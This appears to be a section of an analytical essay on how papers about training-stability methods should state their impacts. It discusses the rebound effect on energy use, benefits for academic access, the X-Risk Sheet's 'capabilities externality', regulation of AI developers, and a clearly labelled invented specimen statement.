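Authors often present saved compute as an environmental benefit. Whether total energy use falls depends on the rebound effect, the increase in use that follows when something becomes cheaper. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on the environmental risks of AI, distinguishes two forms, drawing partly on a 2025 paper by Luccioni, Strubell and colleagues. In a direct rebound, people use the more efficient system more. In an indirect rebound, they spend the saved money or time on something else that consumes resources. The report argues that companies under market pressure systematically reinvest such savings in growth.

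*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names two conditions for a direct rebound: better efficiency and elastic demand for computing, meaning that demand responds to price. Economists measure this response by the elasticity ε, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If a method makes training s times as efficient and its price falls in proportion, and if ε is constant, total energy use changes by a factor of

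s^(ε − 1).

The table applies this to the 12.5% example and to DORA's maximum speedup of 2.12.

| Elasticity of demand | Energy use if s = 1.125 | Energy use if s = 2.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | −11% | −53% |
| 0.5 | −6% | −31% |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | +6% | +46% |

Authors who claim that a faster method reduces total emissions are therefore assuming an elasticity below one. If they count the full saving per run as a reduction in the total, they are assuming an elasticity of zero. None of the sources here measures the elasticity for training compute, but Google's statements suggest that growing demand may offset some of the efficiency gains. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) quotes Google as saying that model optimisation cut the energy for training a model by a factor of up to 100, and that the energy for a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps fell by a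 factor of 33 in a year. Google nevertheless said that rising energy demand from AI could make it harder to cut emissions.

The rise in computing use alongside efficiency is consistent with an elasticity above one, but doesn't prove it. Companies might have bought just as much computing without the efficiency gains, because investors offered them money or because larger models kept performing better. Authors can safely claim that a method saves energy per run, but to claim that it lowers total energy use, they would need evidence that developers won't train more.

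Researchers who specialise in sustainable computing often leave out the rebound effect as well. *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026) examines papers from a venue devoted to computing within ecological limits. About 60% of them mention efficiency, but only around 20% also discuss the rebound effect.

### Access for academic groups

Authors also often claim that stability gains widen access for researchers. The evidence above gives some reason to doubt that they widen it much. If better methods help most at large scale, university groups gain less from them than companies do. Small models also rarely fail in the same way unless researchers choose unusually high learning rates, as Wortsman and colleagues did on purpose. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions that academic laboratories already work, to some extent, on making better use of small runs. A method that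 helps them do this may be worth more to them than one that prevents spikes in runs they cannot afford.

Academic groups benefit from open weights. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. Pilz and colleagues note that released weights let independent researchers examine a large developer's model. Both benefits come from access to finished models, and a stability gain contributes to that access only by helping the developer who trains and releases them. None of these studies measures whether a stability method has let an academic group train a model that it previously could not. An author who claims such a benefit could name the hardware and budget at which the method makes that training possible.

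### Whether faster progress belongs in a paper's statement

Some researchers consider faster progress harmful in itself, even when nobody misuses the result. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers who work on AI safety. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Researchers describe how their work might hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks, and tick a box if it helps with any of a long list of general goals, including efficiency, scalability and optimization. Work that makes training more stable would help with all three.

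The sheet draws on differential technology development, an idea associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people should try to advance protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply it by asking researchers to measure a method's effect on both a safety goal and general performance. If a method makes a model better at detecting unusual inputs only because the whole model is more capable, the method has not improved safety relative to capability. They call the general improvement a "capabilities externality". A stability gain is almost entirely a general improvement, since it makes both a monitoring system and the model it monitors easier to train.

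It seems fair to ask stability papers to report this effect, since they usually aim for faster or larger training. But the sheet would need changes. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote it for safety research, and they describe the effect of greater capabilities on safety as mixed, because more capable models can avoid some failures and cause others. Nearly every paper on training methods would tick the same box, so the tick would be as uninformative as ICML's standard sentence. Hendrycks and Mazeika also write that general capabilities are "obviously not neglected". If many other groups are working on the same problem, one more paper probably makes little difference. Reporting the size of the gain would be more useful to readers than ticking a box.

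Others would say that stability gains are mainly beneficial. A failed run uses electricity, hardware and engineers' time without producing a usable model, so preventing it is an improvement even if the developer spends all the savings on more training. Developers who can predict when a run will finish can also plan safety tests around it. These are good reasons to publish such methods, but the benefits and risks come from the same savings. Authors can reasonably call both small if the saving is 1%, but they can't promise cheaper training for everyone and also call the effect on misuse negligible.

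A third view is that governments should address pace and misuse by regulating the companies that train and release large models. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require these companies to test for dangerous capabilities and share information about risks, and to consider overseeing large computing clusters. This is more practical than relying on impact statements because a company knows what its model can do and can withhold it, while the inventor of an optimizer usually doesn't know who will use it or for what. Regulating companies also covers methods they never publish.

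The access effect limits how long oversight of a few large companies can work. As training gets cheaper, more developers can build a given model, and that oversight doesn't cover them. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect it to address the most severe risks only "for a time". Regulators also need to know how fast costs are falling, and papers on training methods are one of the few public sources of that information. This view therefore justifies leaving predictions about misuse out of a paper, but not leaving out the size of the savings.

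The speed of AI development is now politically contested. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. In November one signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed giving governments the power to block risky training, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The letter doesn't mention impact statements or training stability, but authors can no longer assume that every reader will see faster scaling as purely beneficial.

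### A specimen statement

The following statement is for an invented paper on a new way to limit gradients. All its numbers are invented too.

> We trained 12 pairs of language models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Three of the 12 runs with query-key normalization and standard clipping failed, on average 60% of the way through, and none of the 12 runs with our method did. After accounting for the 2% our method adds to the time per step, we estimate that it saves 15% of the compute needed for one successful run at this size. It is most useful to developers who train models of this size or larger from scratch, because we saw no such failures when fine-tuning existing models. We release the code, which works on standard hardware, but no trained models. We do not know whether the saving holds for larger models, or whether developers would use it to cut costs or to train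 the larger models we designed the method for.

Readers learn from the opening sentence what the method was compared with. The method would have looked better against a baseline with no protection at all. Readers can also see how few failures the result depends on. A method that still failed 20% of the time would have a 7% chance of showing no failures in 12 runs.

Readers can recompute the estimated saving with the earlier cost formula. A failure rate of 25%, with failures 60% of the way through, gives an expected cost of 1.2C. The new method costs 1.02C, which is 15% less. This estimate is uncertain because the failure rate comes from only three failures in 12 runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, which would put the saving between 1% and 43%, even if the new method never fails.

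Other researchers can test the claim about users by fine-tuning models with and without the method. The claim also matters for misuse, because it implies that the method offers little to someone who only wants to adapt a downloaded model.

Readers can check the sentence about the release to see whether others can use the method immediately and whether the paper releases a new model. A new model would raise separate questions about what it can do.

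The last sentence identifies the experiment still missing, a comparison at larger scale. It also states the method's purpose, which readers can compare with the introduction. If the authors promise larger models in the introduction but only lower energy use in the impact statement, a reviewer can ask which they expect.
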